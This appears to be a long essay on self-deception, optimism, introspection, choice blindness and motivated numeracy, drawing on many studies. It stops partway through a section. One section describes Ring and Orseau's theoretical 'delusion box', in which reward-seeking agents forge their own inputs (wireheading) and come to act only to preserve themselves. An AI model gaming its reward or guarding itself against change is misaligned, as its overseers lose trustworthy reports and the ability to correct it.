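### What optimism is worth

A belief that makes eight seconds of waiting easier has some value even if it is false. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Brunnermeier and Parker asked how optimistic people would be if their beliefs made them as well off as possible over their whole lives. In their economic model, optimism makes people happier now because they enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, but it also leads to worse decisions because they act on their beliefs.

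Suppose a novelist is waiting to hear from a publisher. Her true chance of acceptance is 40%, and acceptance would bring her 100 more units of happiness than rejection. Each percentage point by which she overestimates her chance gives her one extra unit of happiness while she waits. But overestimating also leads her to spend too much money in the meantime, which reduces her happiness by 0.05 times the square of her error in percentage points.

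| Her belief | Error (points) | Gain from anticipation | Loss from overspending | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 45% | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 60% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 70% | 30 | 30 | 45 | −15 |

The loss is tiny at first because her spending was already at its best level, and small changes from that level make very little difference. Economists call the gain first-order because it grows in proportion to the error, and the loss second-order because it grows with the square of the error. Doubling her error from 10 points to 20 doubles the gain but quadruples the loss. She does best if she believes her chance is 50%.

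The example leaves out how overspending would affect what she looks forward to. The full model counts this. In a two-period version that Brunnermeier and Parker present, a person consumes only in the second period, and her well-being is

½ β Ê[u(c₂)] + ½ β E[u(c₂)].

Here u(c₂) is the satisfaction she gets from what she consumes, and β is a discount for the future. Ê is an average that uses her own probabilities, while E uses the true ones. The first term is the pleasure of looking forward, and the second is the satisfaction she will get on average. Her beliefs affect the second term only through her decisions. Accurate beliefs are best for her only if looking forward gives her no pleasure or that pleasure does not count toward her well-being.

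In the model, a person can overestimate her chance of winning a lottery, but she cannot believe that she will win without a ticket. She also cannot know that she is biased. If the novelist knew that she had added ten points to her estimate, she could subtract them and lose the pleasure. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that the process is unconscious and that people cannot work back from their beliefs to the true probabilities. So this kind of illusion benefits only someone who doesn't detect it.

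Engelmann and colleagues adapted this idea to their own experiments. If people trade comfort against accuracy, the amount of wishful thinking should be

2σqZ / (M + 2λ),

where σ is how much a person minds waiting for something bad, q is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, Z is how bad the shock would be, M is the bonus for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to misread the pattern. Wishful thinking should therefore increase with the size of the threat and decrease with the size of the bonus.

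The results gave little support to either prediction. When the experimenters made the bonus up to 200 times as large, people took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but in the first three experiments they were just as wishful. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but not significantly more wishful. In the dot experiment, a larger bonus did reduce wishful thinking among people who sometimes counted the dots, since counting gave them clearer evidence. There was also little support for Kunda's suspicion that higher stakes might increase bias.

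Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people do not weigh the harms of a comforting belief against its benefits each time. They suggest that self-deception is nearly automatic and takes no effort until the evidence becomes too clear to misread. The threshold explanation of Josh's belief about his chocolate has a similar problem. A large penalty for either mistake should have made the two errors about equally bad and moved people's thresholds back toward 50%. People may still think more carefully about their savings than about a patch on a screen, but the novelist should not assume that her optimism will stop at the most useful point.

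Jan Engelmann says in *Making the future too bright* (2024), a University of Amsterdam press release, that wishful thinking helps people cope with anxiety. He and his colleague Joël van der Weele worry about cases where it stops people from getting information or acting on it, such as when they avoid a doctor because they think everything will be fine. That fits the experiments, because a test result would remove the ambiguity that the patient's hope depends on.

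### Are illusions healthy?

The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued more broadly in *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988) that mentally healthy people typically think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic about the future. In their view, these illusions help people to be happy, care about others and work productively.

It is hard to tell who has an illusion about themselves. If most people say they are kinder than average, some are probably wrong, but others are right. People who speak well of themselves can also be expected to say that they are happy. In *Overly Positive Self-Evaluations and Personality* (1995), Randall Colvin, Jack Block and David Funder tried to avoid both problems by comparing people's descriptions of themselves with those given by friends or trained examiners. People who rated themselves more favourably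 than others rated them tended to have poorer social skills and to be less well adjusted. In the long-term studies, this was true both five years before the comparison and five years after it. Friends and examiners can be wrong too, but they have less reason to flatter the person.

Taylor and Brown's claim drew support from depressive realism, the idea that depressed people see the world more accurately. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported the classic evidence in *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (1979). Students chose whether to press a button, watched whether a green light came on, and then estimated how much control they had over it. When they had none, depressed students were more accurate than the others, who often thought they had some control, particularly if the light came on frequently or won them money.

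The finding has not held up well. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Amelia Dev and colleagues repeated the experiment with online participants and with students. In the online group, people with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control more, which is the opposite of the original result. Among the students, depression made little difference. Even the original result would have been ambiguous, because a person who always gives low estimates will be right when she has no control and wrong when she has a lot. Her accuracy in the first case need not come from seeing things clearly. The original result also would not show that the students who were not depressed were healthy because they overestimated their control.

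Some illusions probably make people feel better, at least for a while. The evidence that mental health depends on them is much weaker, and it gives a person who wants to see herself accurately little reason to fear that succeeding will make her depressed.

### Fooling others and keeping going

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed a different benefit in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Animals that deceive each other will also evolve ways of spotting deception. A liar may give himself away by seeming nervous or by knowing something he should not know, but not if he believes his own false story. Trivers suggested that natural selection might therefore favour some self-deception, because it makes people better at deceiving others.

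Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of this theory in two experiments with 688 people in all, reported in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). After a difficult mental task, half the participants learned that they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their performance. Those who expected to have to persuade someone were more overconfident than the rest. The experimenters also gave participants unreliable feedback, which by chance raised some people's confidence and lowered others'. Those whose confidence it raised were more persuasive.

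Without the random feedback, the confident people might have been persuasive simply because they had done better. The experiments show that people become more confident when they stand to gain from it, and that they do gain from it. They cannot show that self-deception evolved for this purpose, since people might learn the same habit from experience. Trivers's theory also covers beliefs that are not comforting. A man suing his neighbour may convince himself that he was wronged more badly than he was, because he will argue his case better if he believes it, even if the belief makes him more miserable.

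The philosopher Amélie Rorty defended some self-deception on more general grounds in *User-Friendly Self-Deception* (1994). She thought it grows out of habits nobody can do without. People have to ignore most of what they could notice, and they could hardly stay in love or finish a long project if they kept returning to every reason for doubt. But she warned that the same habits can keep someone in a hopeless marriage or a failing business, so she recommended a watchful ambivalence toward self-deception instead of trying to get rid of it.

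Rorty's argument is strongest against the idea that people should examine all their beliefs all the time. It is less clear that perseverance requires a false belief. The novelist could accept that her chance is 40%, decide that the book is worth writing anyway, and avoid thinking about the odds while she works. If she can do that, she gets the benefit Rorty describes without deceiving herself. But a person who gives up whenever she knows the true odds may achieve more if she overestimates them.

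Someone who wanted to keep only the harmless illusions would have to judge, for example, that ten points of optimism will do no damage. To do that, she has to know roughly what her real chances are and what depends on them, and then she no longer has the illusion. She could leave the choice to an unconscious process, as in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, but the experiments with shocks and losses suggest that this process does not adjust very precisely.

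### Would an ideal agent choose illusion?

An agent with perfect reasoning and no unconscious biases might still prefer false beliefs if it could give them to itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this possibility with an idealised agent modelled on AIXI, a theoretical machine with unlimited computing power that learns about its surroundings and acts to get the best result. They added a "delusion box", which lets the agent change its own inputs however it likes. Clifford's shipowner would have had something similar if he could have forged the telegrams that told him where his ships were, and then forgotten doing so.

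Whether an agent would use the box depends on its goal. Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent. One of them, the reinforcement-learning agent, tries to get as much reward as possible, and it receives that reward as part of its input. LessWrong's *delusion box* explains that if such an agent could replace its input with whatever signals the greatest reward, it would do so regardless of what happened outside. Similarly, an owner who wanted only to read good telegrams would forge them, even if all his ships sank.

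Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also judges whether it has reached its goal by what it observes, so it can use the box to make itself observe success. Their prediction-seeking agent is meant to predict its next observation correctly, and the box makes this easy because the agent can use it to feed itself the same observation forever. The agent would then predict its inputs perfectly while knowing nothing about what was happening around it.

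A knowledge-seeking agent wants observations it cannot yet predict, because those teach it something. It has little use for the box, where it would only be reading messages it had written itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it is the only one of the four agents that behaves completely as expected. But the same motive could do harm, since a shipowner who cared only about learning might let an old ship sail to find out whether it would sink.

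The reinforcement-learning agent keeps some interest in the world even after it has the box. Ring and Orseau also allow the environment to alter the agent's code, and under reasonable conditions the agent then behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. It can supply its own reward for as long as it exists, so damage to its code is the main remaining threat to that reward. It would still need accurate information about threats to itself, but not about the things its reward was supposed to measure.

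Another design has the agent value the state of the world, as its own model represents it, instead of its inputs. When this agent considers using the box, it predicts that the telegrams will say the ship is safe while the ship lies at the bottom of the sea. Because it cares about the ship, it gives the plan a low score. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this as the natural way to avoid wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its own reward instead of earning it. The approach needs an accurate model of the world. On the same page, the reply is that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler problems, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair.

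That reply is fair as a comparison of dangers, but a comforting illusion is itself an inaccuracy in the model. An agent that cares about the world has a good reason to refuse a delusion it knows it is being offered, but that reason doesn't protect it from a bias that changes its model without its noticing. Clifford's shipowner may well have cared about the emigrants, and he might have been horrified by an offer of forged telegrams. Yet he ended up deceived in much the same way by thinking about the ship's past voyages, and it never seemed to him that he was choosing to be deceived.

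## Introspection: what people can see of the causes of their beliefs

Clifford thought that his shipowner could have discovered his self-deception by examining himself honestly. The shipowner could easily have told a friend what he believed, which was that the ship was sound. If the friend had asked why he believed it, he would have cited the storms she had survived and left out the price of an overhaul, sincerely but mistakenly leaving out a cause of his belief.

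Introspection is a way of learning about your own mental states that nobody else can use to learn about them. People can usually tell what they believe by introspection, although Funkhouser's account of Ellen allows for mistakes even about that. To detect a comforting illusion, a person also has to know why she believes something, and it is much less clear that she can learn this by introspection.

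### Reasons that were not causes

The best-known evidence that introspection doesn't show people the causes of their beliefs comes from a sham consumer survey. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, perhaps because shoppers like to look at everything before they choose. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it, and many looked worried, as if they had misunderstood the question or were talking to a madman.

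Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely explaining a choice or belief by something that did not cause it. Nisbett and Wilson also found it when they had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, having learned a related pair raised the chance that a student would give the expected word (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

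In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. Most students who saw the warm version found his accent, looks and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version said his accent and manner had made them dislike him, which was the reverse of what had happened.

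People also reported influences that did not exist. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one. Others read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, with or without a description of her messy crib. The description made no difference to how moved they were, but 86% of those who read it thought it had made the passage more moving, and students who had not read it predicted much the same.

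That agreement suggested to Nisbett and Wilson that people find their reasons by applying a general theory about what would plausibly influence anyone, rather than by observing what influenced them. The theory gives the right answer when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, as it often is, but fails when the cause is something like an item's position on a table.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that some shoppers may have suspected the truth and kept quiet to avoid looking silly. The experiment also cannot show which shoppers were swayed by position, because some would have chosen the right-hand pair of stockings wherever it lay.

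*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a deeper, philosophical objection. It argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its causes, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the fabrics and that one seemed finer to her. The fabric's position made it seem finer, but she never considered its position. This may well answer the charge that introspection is untrustworthy, but it does not help the shipowner. His wish to avoid the expense likewise made the ship's record seem reassuring without ever appearing among his reasons, so he could have described his deliberations perfectly and still missed its influence.

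### Secretly switched choices

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that nobody was continuing this research, and offered a method that can catch an individual giving a false reason. In the original experiment, which Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on three of the fifteen trials he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. The researchers call the failure to notice such a swap choice blindness.

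People noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. The total was no more than 26% even when Johansson and colleagues counted every later sign of suspicion. People were no more likely to notice a switch when the two faces looked very different. They explained choices they had not made in as much detail, and as confidently, as choices they had made. Some of these explanations must have been false, because they cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the person had picked a blonde. Others could only have been about the original face, as when one person cited the woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

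Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles and others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. A slip of paper carrying some of the statements then stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing versions with the opposite meaning. The ratings themselves did not change, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to support it strongly.

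The experimenters asked participants to read out these answers and explain them. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued unmistakably for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Those who noticed a reversal usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, moved the test online and used the kind of judgment developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI-written answers and picked the better answer in each pair. On four trials, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. People objected to 18 of the 200 switches (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

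One participant had to choose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and picked the one that said Venus shines brightly in the morning sky. The page then displayed the other explanation, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this second explanation as specific and accurate, citing its claim about Lucifer.

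Of the 182 justifications that raised no objection, 42 drew on the substituted answer and so were plain confabulations. Another 69 matched the answer the person had really chosen, and 71 were too vague to match to either ("Good response. I like it"). Language models sorted the justifications, with some human checking, so the exact numbers are open to question. On these figures, people clearly made up a reason for the wrong answer in about a fifth of the switches, well below the 91% in which they raised no objection.

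Twenty participants showed some awareness of the switching, either at the time or in a questionnaire afterwards. Those who described it in the questionnaire had let most of their own switches pass, and nine of them had objected to none. They may have understood only later what had happened, or they may have known all along and said nothing, in which case they were not blind to their choices.

### Silence and blindness

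Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, designed an experiment to separate noticing a switched choice from reporting it. They asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two photographs, and eight times per person they presented the rejected photograph as the chosen one. It stayed on the screen for five seconds before the person had to speak, while a camera measured their pupils, which tend to widen with surprise.

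People reported 56% of the switches at the time. Afterwards they looked at a sheet showing all the pairs of photographs and picked out the ones they thought had been switched, which brought the total detected to 92%. Someone might pass this memory test without having noticed a switch earlier, by seeing both photographs again and realising which she preferred. But 30 of the 41 had already mentioned the switching before the experimenters explained it. Their pupils also widened at the wrong photographs, including those they didn't comment on.

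Ten people had reported nothing during the experiment, but nine of them later said they had assumed the wrong photographs were part of it. Eight of the ten admitted making up reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen. That is politeness or obedience, not confabulation, because they did not believe what they were saying. Others noticed the mismatch but explained it away by thinking they had pressed the wrong key.

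The studies differ widely in how much people noticed, as the table shows.

| Study | What people judged | Noticed at the time | Including later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | 13% | At most 26% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral principles | 34% | 44% |
| Hall and colleagues | Current moral issues | 49% | 50% |
| Wu | AI-written answers | 9% | Not counted per switch |
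| Grassi and colleagues | Photographs | 56% | 92% |

Grassi and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on choice blindness in general, which seems too strong. Their participants had eight switches to notice instead of two to four, had longer to look, and became more likely to speak up as the experiment went on. The earlier researchers also questioned people afterwards, and few claimed to have noticed. Hall and colleagues had told people that nobody would judge their opinions, and anyone can say without embarrassment that they ticked the wrong box. Wu's online participants had no experimenter to please, though they did have approval ratings to protect, which might discourage them from complaining.

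Hidden awareness, in which people know something but keep quiet about it, also fails to explain the opposite mistake. In an experiment reported in *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), when people reached the face they wanted by making the wrong movement, they rejected it very confidently. They seem to have inferred their choice partly from their hand movements.

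### When people know their reasons

If people only guessed at their reasons, an outsider with the same information should guess as well as they do. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this with several hundred Americans in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent, which differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Afterwards they said how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices and compared them with what people said.

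The two sets of weights correlated at 0.80 on average in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and at 0.57 for choices between films. Researchers who study decisions had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Other participants then saw all of someone else's choices and earned money for working out that person's weights. Their estimates correlated at about 0.63 for the homes and 0.32 for the films. The people who made the choices therefore knew something about them that they could not have learned by watching themselves choose, and introspection is the obvious explanation.

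This is good evidence against the view that all reports of reasons are guesses. But Morris and colleagues had told people beforehand to pay attention to how they chose, and few people do that when forming an opinion about their own business or child. The questionnaire also listed the nine features that could matter, so a person who had favoured whichever home appeared on the right would have had nowhere to say so, even if she had known. The study shows that people can often say how much weight they gave to the things they were considering. That is compatible with the finding about the shoppers, who failed to report something they had not been considering at all.

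Accuracy also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others. So a person's feeling that she knows her own mind is not evidence that she does.

### Beliefs that matter

People's mistakes about stockings, strangers' faces, or AI-written answers they had read once do not show that they are equally mistaken about beliefs they cherish, such as those about their marriages or their religion. The moral survey gives some idea of how much strength of opinion matters. People noticed more reversals when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed 31% of those where they had marked one end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral views in general did no better than the rest. Politically active people did seem to notice more reversals on issues in the news.

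But a switch is the wrong test for most cherished beliefs. The mother who believes in her son's innocence would notice at once if someone handed her a statement saying that she thought him guilty, but knowing what she believes does not tell her why she believes it. The study of the teacher is a closer comparison. The businesswoman hopes that her company will survive, and her hope makes a slightly better month look to her like a recovery. When her sister asks why she is hopeful, she points to that month. Like the students, she mistakes the effect for the cause, and each figure she looks at seems to confirm her explanation.

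The businesswoman may be in a worse position than the participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose dull topics so that nobody would have a motive to deny being influenced, but she has a motive, because admitting that her optimism comes from hope would make her less optimistic.

However, most people know that hope affects belief, while few know that an item's position affects what they buy. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people explain their own behavior using common theories about causes, people should find it easier to name a wish as a cause. The mother who says she believes in her son because she is his mother may be right without having observed her love affecting her belief. She only had to apply to herself what she knows about mothers, although the bias blind spot makes people slow to do this.

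Knowing what commonly distorts judgment can also lead people to see a distortion where there is none. The students who blamed the power saw reasonably believed that noise spoils films, but they were wrong about its effect on them. A woman who knows that people believe what they want to believe may attribute her confidence in her son's innocence to love when it really rests on a good alibi, and so distrust a belief she has good reason to hold.

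The causes become even harder to recover as time passes. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions, apparently by free choice, and moved toward the opinions they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinion. They didn't know they had changed their minds, so they had no reason to wonder why. People can also come to believe the reasons they invent. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review of research on consciousness, switching people's answers in a moral survey has produced lasting changes in their attitudes. Someone who defends a switched answer today may sincerely hold it next month and remember the arguments she gave for it.

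### A limit on perfect introspection

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson gave an argument that would apply to any observer with finite powers of discrimination, even though all these failures might be peculiar to human beings. He calls a condition luminous if anyone in it is always in a position to know that they are in it. Feeling cold seems like an ideal example, since it is hard to see how someone could feel cold without being able to tell.

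Imagine a woman who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. She attends to how she feels all morning. Now divide the morning into milliseconds, so that her feeling never changes noticeably from one moment to the next. The argument then runs as follows:

1. At dawn she feels cold.
2. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she feels cold. (This is what luminosity would imply, as she is paying full attention.)
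3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.

She feels cold at dawn, so by step 2 she knows it, and by step 3 she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating these two steps for every millisecond of a six-hour morning, more than 21 million times, leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon. But in the story she feels cold at dawn and hot at noon, so step 2 or step 3 must be wrong.

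Williamson defends step 3 by appealing to what knowledge requires. From one millisecond to the next, her feeling and her confidence that she is cold barely change. If she had stopped feeling cold by the later moment, her confidence then would be misplaced, and her confidence a millisecond earlier would have been only narrowly correct, which is too close to luck to count as knowledge. He therefore rejects step 2 and concludes that at some point in the morning she feels cold but is not in a position to know it.

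Selim Berker and other critics reply that Williamson's argument treats a feeling and the judgment about it as separate things, like the temperature of a room and a thermometer reading that can be slightly off. They suggest that feeling cold may consist partly in being disposed to judge, when you think about it, that you feel cold. In that case the judgment would stop exactly when the feeling stopped. She would run no risk of judging wrongly a millisecond later, and step 3 would fail at the last moment of feeling cold. A defender of Williamson can answer that her confidence would fade gradually, but the objection is serious for sensations such as cold and pain.

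It is much weaker when applied to the causes of a belief. Whether hope is sustaining the businesswoman's optimism does not depend on whether she thinks it is. If it did, Clifford's shipowner would have been right about his reasons simply because he thought he was.

Suppose she is a perfect introspector in that she overlooks nothing and has no motive to look away, but her judgment still has limited precision. Say that hope adds some points to her confidence that the company will recover, that the effect matters if it reaches ten points, and that she can sense it to within two. If hope adds nine or eleven points, she cannot know whether the effect matters, because she cannot tell the two amounts apart. She can know that the effect is too small to matter only if it is below eight points. To know that she knows this, she needs another two points of margin, so the effect must be below six.

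Sharper introspection would narrow the doubtful zone. If she could sense the effect to within a tenth of a point, she would be in doubt only between 9.9 and 10.1. The zone would disappear only if her precision were unlimited, and no creature or machine has that. But Williamson's argument applies only to borderline cases, and she would know if hope were adding forty points.

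## Intelligence: whether cleverness protects

Even if the businesswoman cannot sense how much hope adds to her confidence, she might be able to infer it. She could read the research on motivated reasoning, recognize herself in it, and lower her forecast. This takes intelligence more than introspection, so clever people may be better at it. But if the second premise of the argument against immunity is right, cleverness will not be enough, because intelligence does not remove the causes of comforting beliefs.

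### The bias blind spot

The businesswoman has to accept that she is biased before she can correct her forecast. This is difficult because people see bias more easily in others than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reports three surveys in which people rated how much various biases affected them and others. They rated themselves as less biased than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, and other travellers at an airport.

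Some of them may have been right, since students might have grounds for thinking they reason more carefully than the average American. The seminar students' answers are harder to excuse, because they were comparing themselves with each other and could not all be less biased than the group's average.

In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average insisted their ratings were accurate, even after reading how a bias might have affected those ratings. In the final study in *The Bias Blind Spot*, people explained their test results in ways that flattered them. They thought a peer who did the same was biased, but saw no bias in their own explanations.

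Vanity probably accounts for some of this. Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, identifies two other causes. One is that people judge others by what they do but judge themselves by introspection. The businesswoman's sister sees her take out a loan after several bad months and calls it wishful thinking. The businesswoman looks inward, finds only a sincere effort to understand the accounts, and concludes that she is being objective. But bias tends to work unconsciously, so she would probably have found the same thing even if she were biased. Her introspection therefore shouldn't change her estimate of how likely she is to be biased.

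The other cause is naive realism, the conviction that one sees things as they are. Someone who believes this will suspect that anyone who disagrees with her is biased.

Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler found in *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (2007) that the blind spot, people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than their peers, persisted even when observers were told what the person they were judging had been thinking. This suggests that lack of access to other people's thoughts is not the only reason people rely on introspection just for themselves. People stopped claiming to be less biased only after the experimenters taught them how much unconscious processes affect judgment. Intelligent people might be more likely to work this out for themselves.

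### Clever people have it too

Intelligent people do not seem to be immune. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, looked for blind spots about seven tendencies, most of them classic reasoning errors such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls someone's estimate toward it. They compared the blind spots with four measures. Two tested ability: the SAT, used in American university admissions, and the cognitive reflection test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. The other two were questionnaires on how much people enjoyed thinking and how open-minded they were.

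None of these qualities reduced the blind spot. Of the 28 correlations, 24 were positive, meaning that people who scored higher had slightly larger blind spots, and 17 were statistically significant. But the effects were small. With 482 participants, a correlation of about 0.09 is enough for significance. The link between SAT scores and the combined blind spot passed a stricter test, but a correlation of 0.15 would pass that test while accounting for only about 2% of the differences between people.

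The journalist Jonah Lehrer took the study to show that smart people are more prone to bias. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a LessWrong post about his piece, points out that West and colleagues say nearly the opposite, since most of the biases psychologists study are weaker in people of higher ability.

If ability reduces most biases, a clever person who calls herself less biased than average may be right, and her apparent blind spot would be accurate self-knowledge. West and colleagues could check this because they had also tested participants for the biases themselves. Cleverer participants generally did no better, so their higher opinion of themselves was unjustified. Participants without a blind spot did no better either, so admitting to bias is evidently not enough to get rid of it.

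Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) developed a more careful measure in *Bias Blind Spot*. Their questionnaire describes 14 biases, and people rate from 1 to 7 how strongly each one affects them and the average American. Someone who gives herself 3 and the average American 5 on every item has a blind spot of 2. Scores changed little when people retook the test, and the questionnaire measured something distinct from intelligence and from decision-making ability. People with larger blind spots were more likely to ignore advice.

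The two studies differ on whether clever people's blind spot is slightly larger than other people's or about the same size, but neither gives any reason to think it is smaller.

### The skin-cream problem

Some psychologists go further and claim that people who reason better are more biased on subjects they care about, because they are better at defending what they already believe. The best-known evidence comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), in which 1,111 American adults saw the results of an invented experiment. One version concerned a new cream for skin rashes.

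| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who did not. Because 298 people used the cream and only 128 did not, the fair comparison is between proportions. About 75% of those who used it got better (223 out of 298), compared with about 84% of those who didn't (107 out of 128), so the patients did better without it. Someone who compares only the raw counts can wrongly conclude that the cream works, because the 223 users who got better far outnumber the 75 who got worse, and also outnumber the 107 non-users who got better.

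Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream helped. In two other versions, the rows were cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime rose or fell. Each person saw one version. Kahan and colleagues also measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

The problem stumped 59% of people. Numerate people did better on the skin-cream versions, where 75% of the most numerate tenth were right, than on the gun versions, where only 57% were. Political views made no real difference to the skin-cream results, but they mattered on the gun versions. Liberal Democrats did better when the numbers showed that a ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when the numbers showed the opposite. People were more likely to find the correct answer if it was one they would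 welcome, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 points among the highly numerate.

Kahan and colleagues explain the larger gap by proposing that numerate people use their skill only when their first impression is unwelcome. Suppose a numerate liberal sees figures showing that a ban reduced crime. At a glance, the figures seem to show that it increased crime, which she doesn't want to believe, so she works out the proportions and gets the right answer. If the figures really show an increase, they seem at a glance to show a decrease, so she stops there and gets the wrong answer.

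They add that this can serve her interests. Her opinion about gun laws has almost no effect on crime, but she could lose friends by holding the wrong one. Her motive is loyalty to a group rather than comfort, but the businesswoman could make the same mistake by checking the arithmetic only in bad months.

### What survived replication

The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, give or take 16, so even the original data were compatible with a much smaller effect. Later researchers have mostly failed to find the effect, though they have not always agreed on what it is. When Ballarini and Sloman reported a failed replication in 2017, a guest post on Kahan's own site (Cultural Cognition Project, 2017) raised questions about what the effect was supposed to be and whether their study tested it convincingly.

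In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) ran a version of the motivated numeracy experiment about immigration with 746 Western Europeans. They reported reproducing the effect but found no sign that highly numerate people were more polarized, which was the surprising part of the original result.

Reviewers also disagree about *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Emil Persson and colleagues, who published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data so that they could not adjust their predictions to fit the results. The philosophical article *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists the study among those that did not find the effect, while Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand classify its results as mixed in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*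 (2023). They count one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced the original result, six that failed to reproduce it, and three that had mixed results.

Kahan had suggested that some replications failed because their samples did not represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative panel, which one of the original researchers agreed was suitable. They preregistered their study and gave 2,355 people Kahan's numbers, this time about one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

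People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. More numerate people did better, by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, the original topic, the effect of a welcome answer was larger among less numerate people. It raised accuracy by 19 points for those of below-average numeracy and by only 2 for the rest, although this difference was not statistically significant.

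The bias does not appear in every study. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, a study of 1,114 people, found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how well they read similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. The bias may depend on people's prior opinions as well as their political identity. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) tested 1,000 Americans and found motivated numeracy when they classified people by their prior opinion about gun control, but not when they classified them by political identity. They preregistered the study only after analysing 429 responses, so their result is less secure than Stagnaro's.

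The numerate liberal's behavior is easier to defend if it depends on her prior beliefs rather than her political identity. People are right to recheck a surprising sum, because surprising sums are more often wrong. Her error would be never rechecking the unsurprising ones. However, Stagnaro and colleagues found that political identity still made a difference of about 8 points after they accounted for prior beliefs.

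People often read evidence more accurately when they like what it shows, but there is little support left for the general claim that cleverer people do this more.

### Fewer mistakes, with the same slant

Intelligence can improve someone's judgment without making her less biased. For example, two people might each judge 100 claims where the right answer is welcome and 100 where it is unwelcome.

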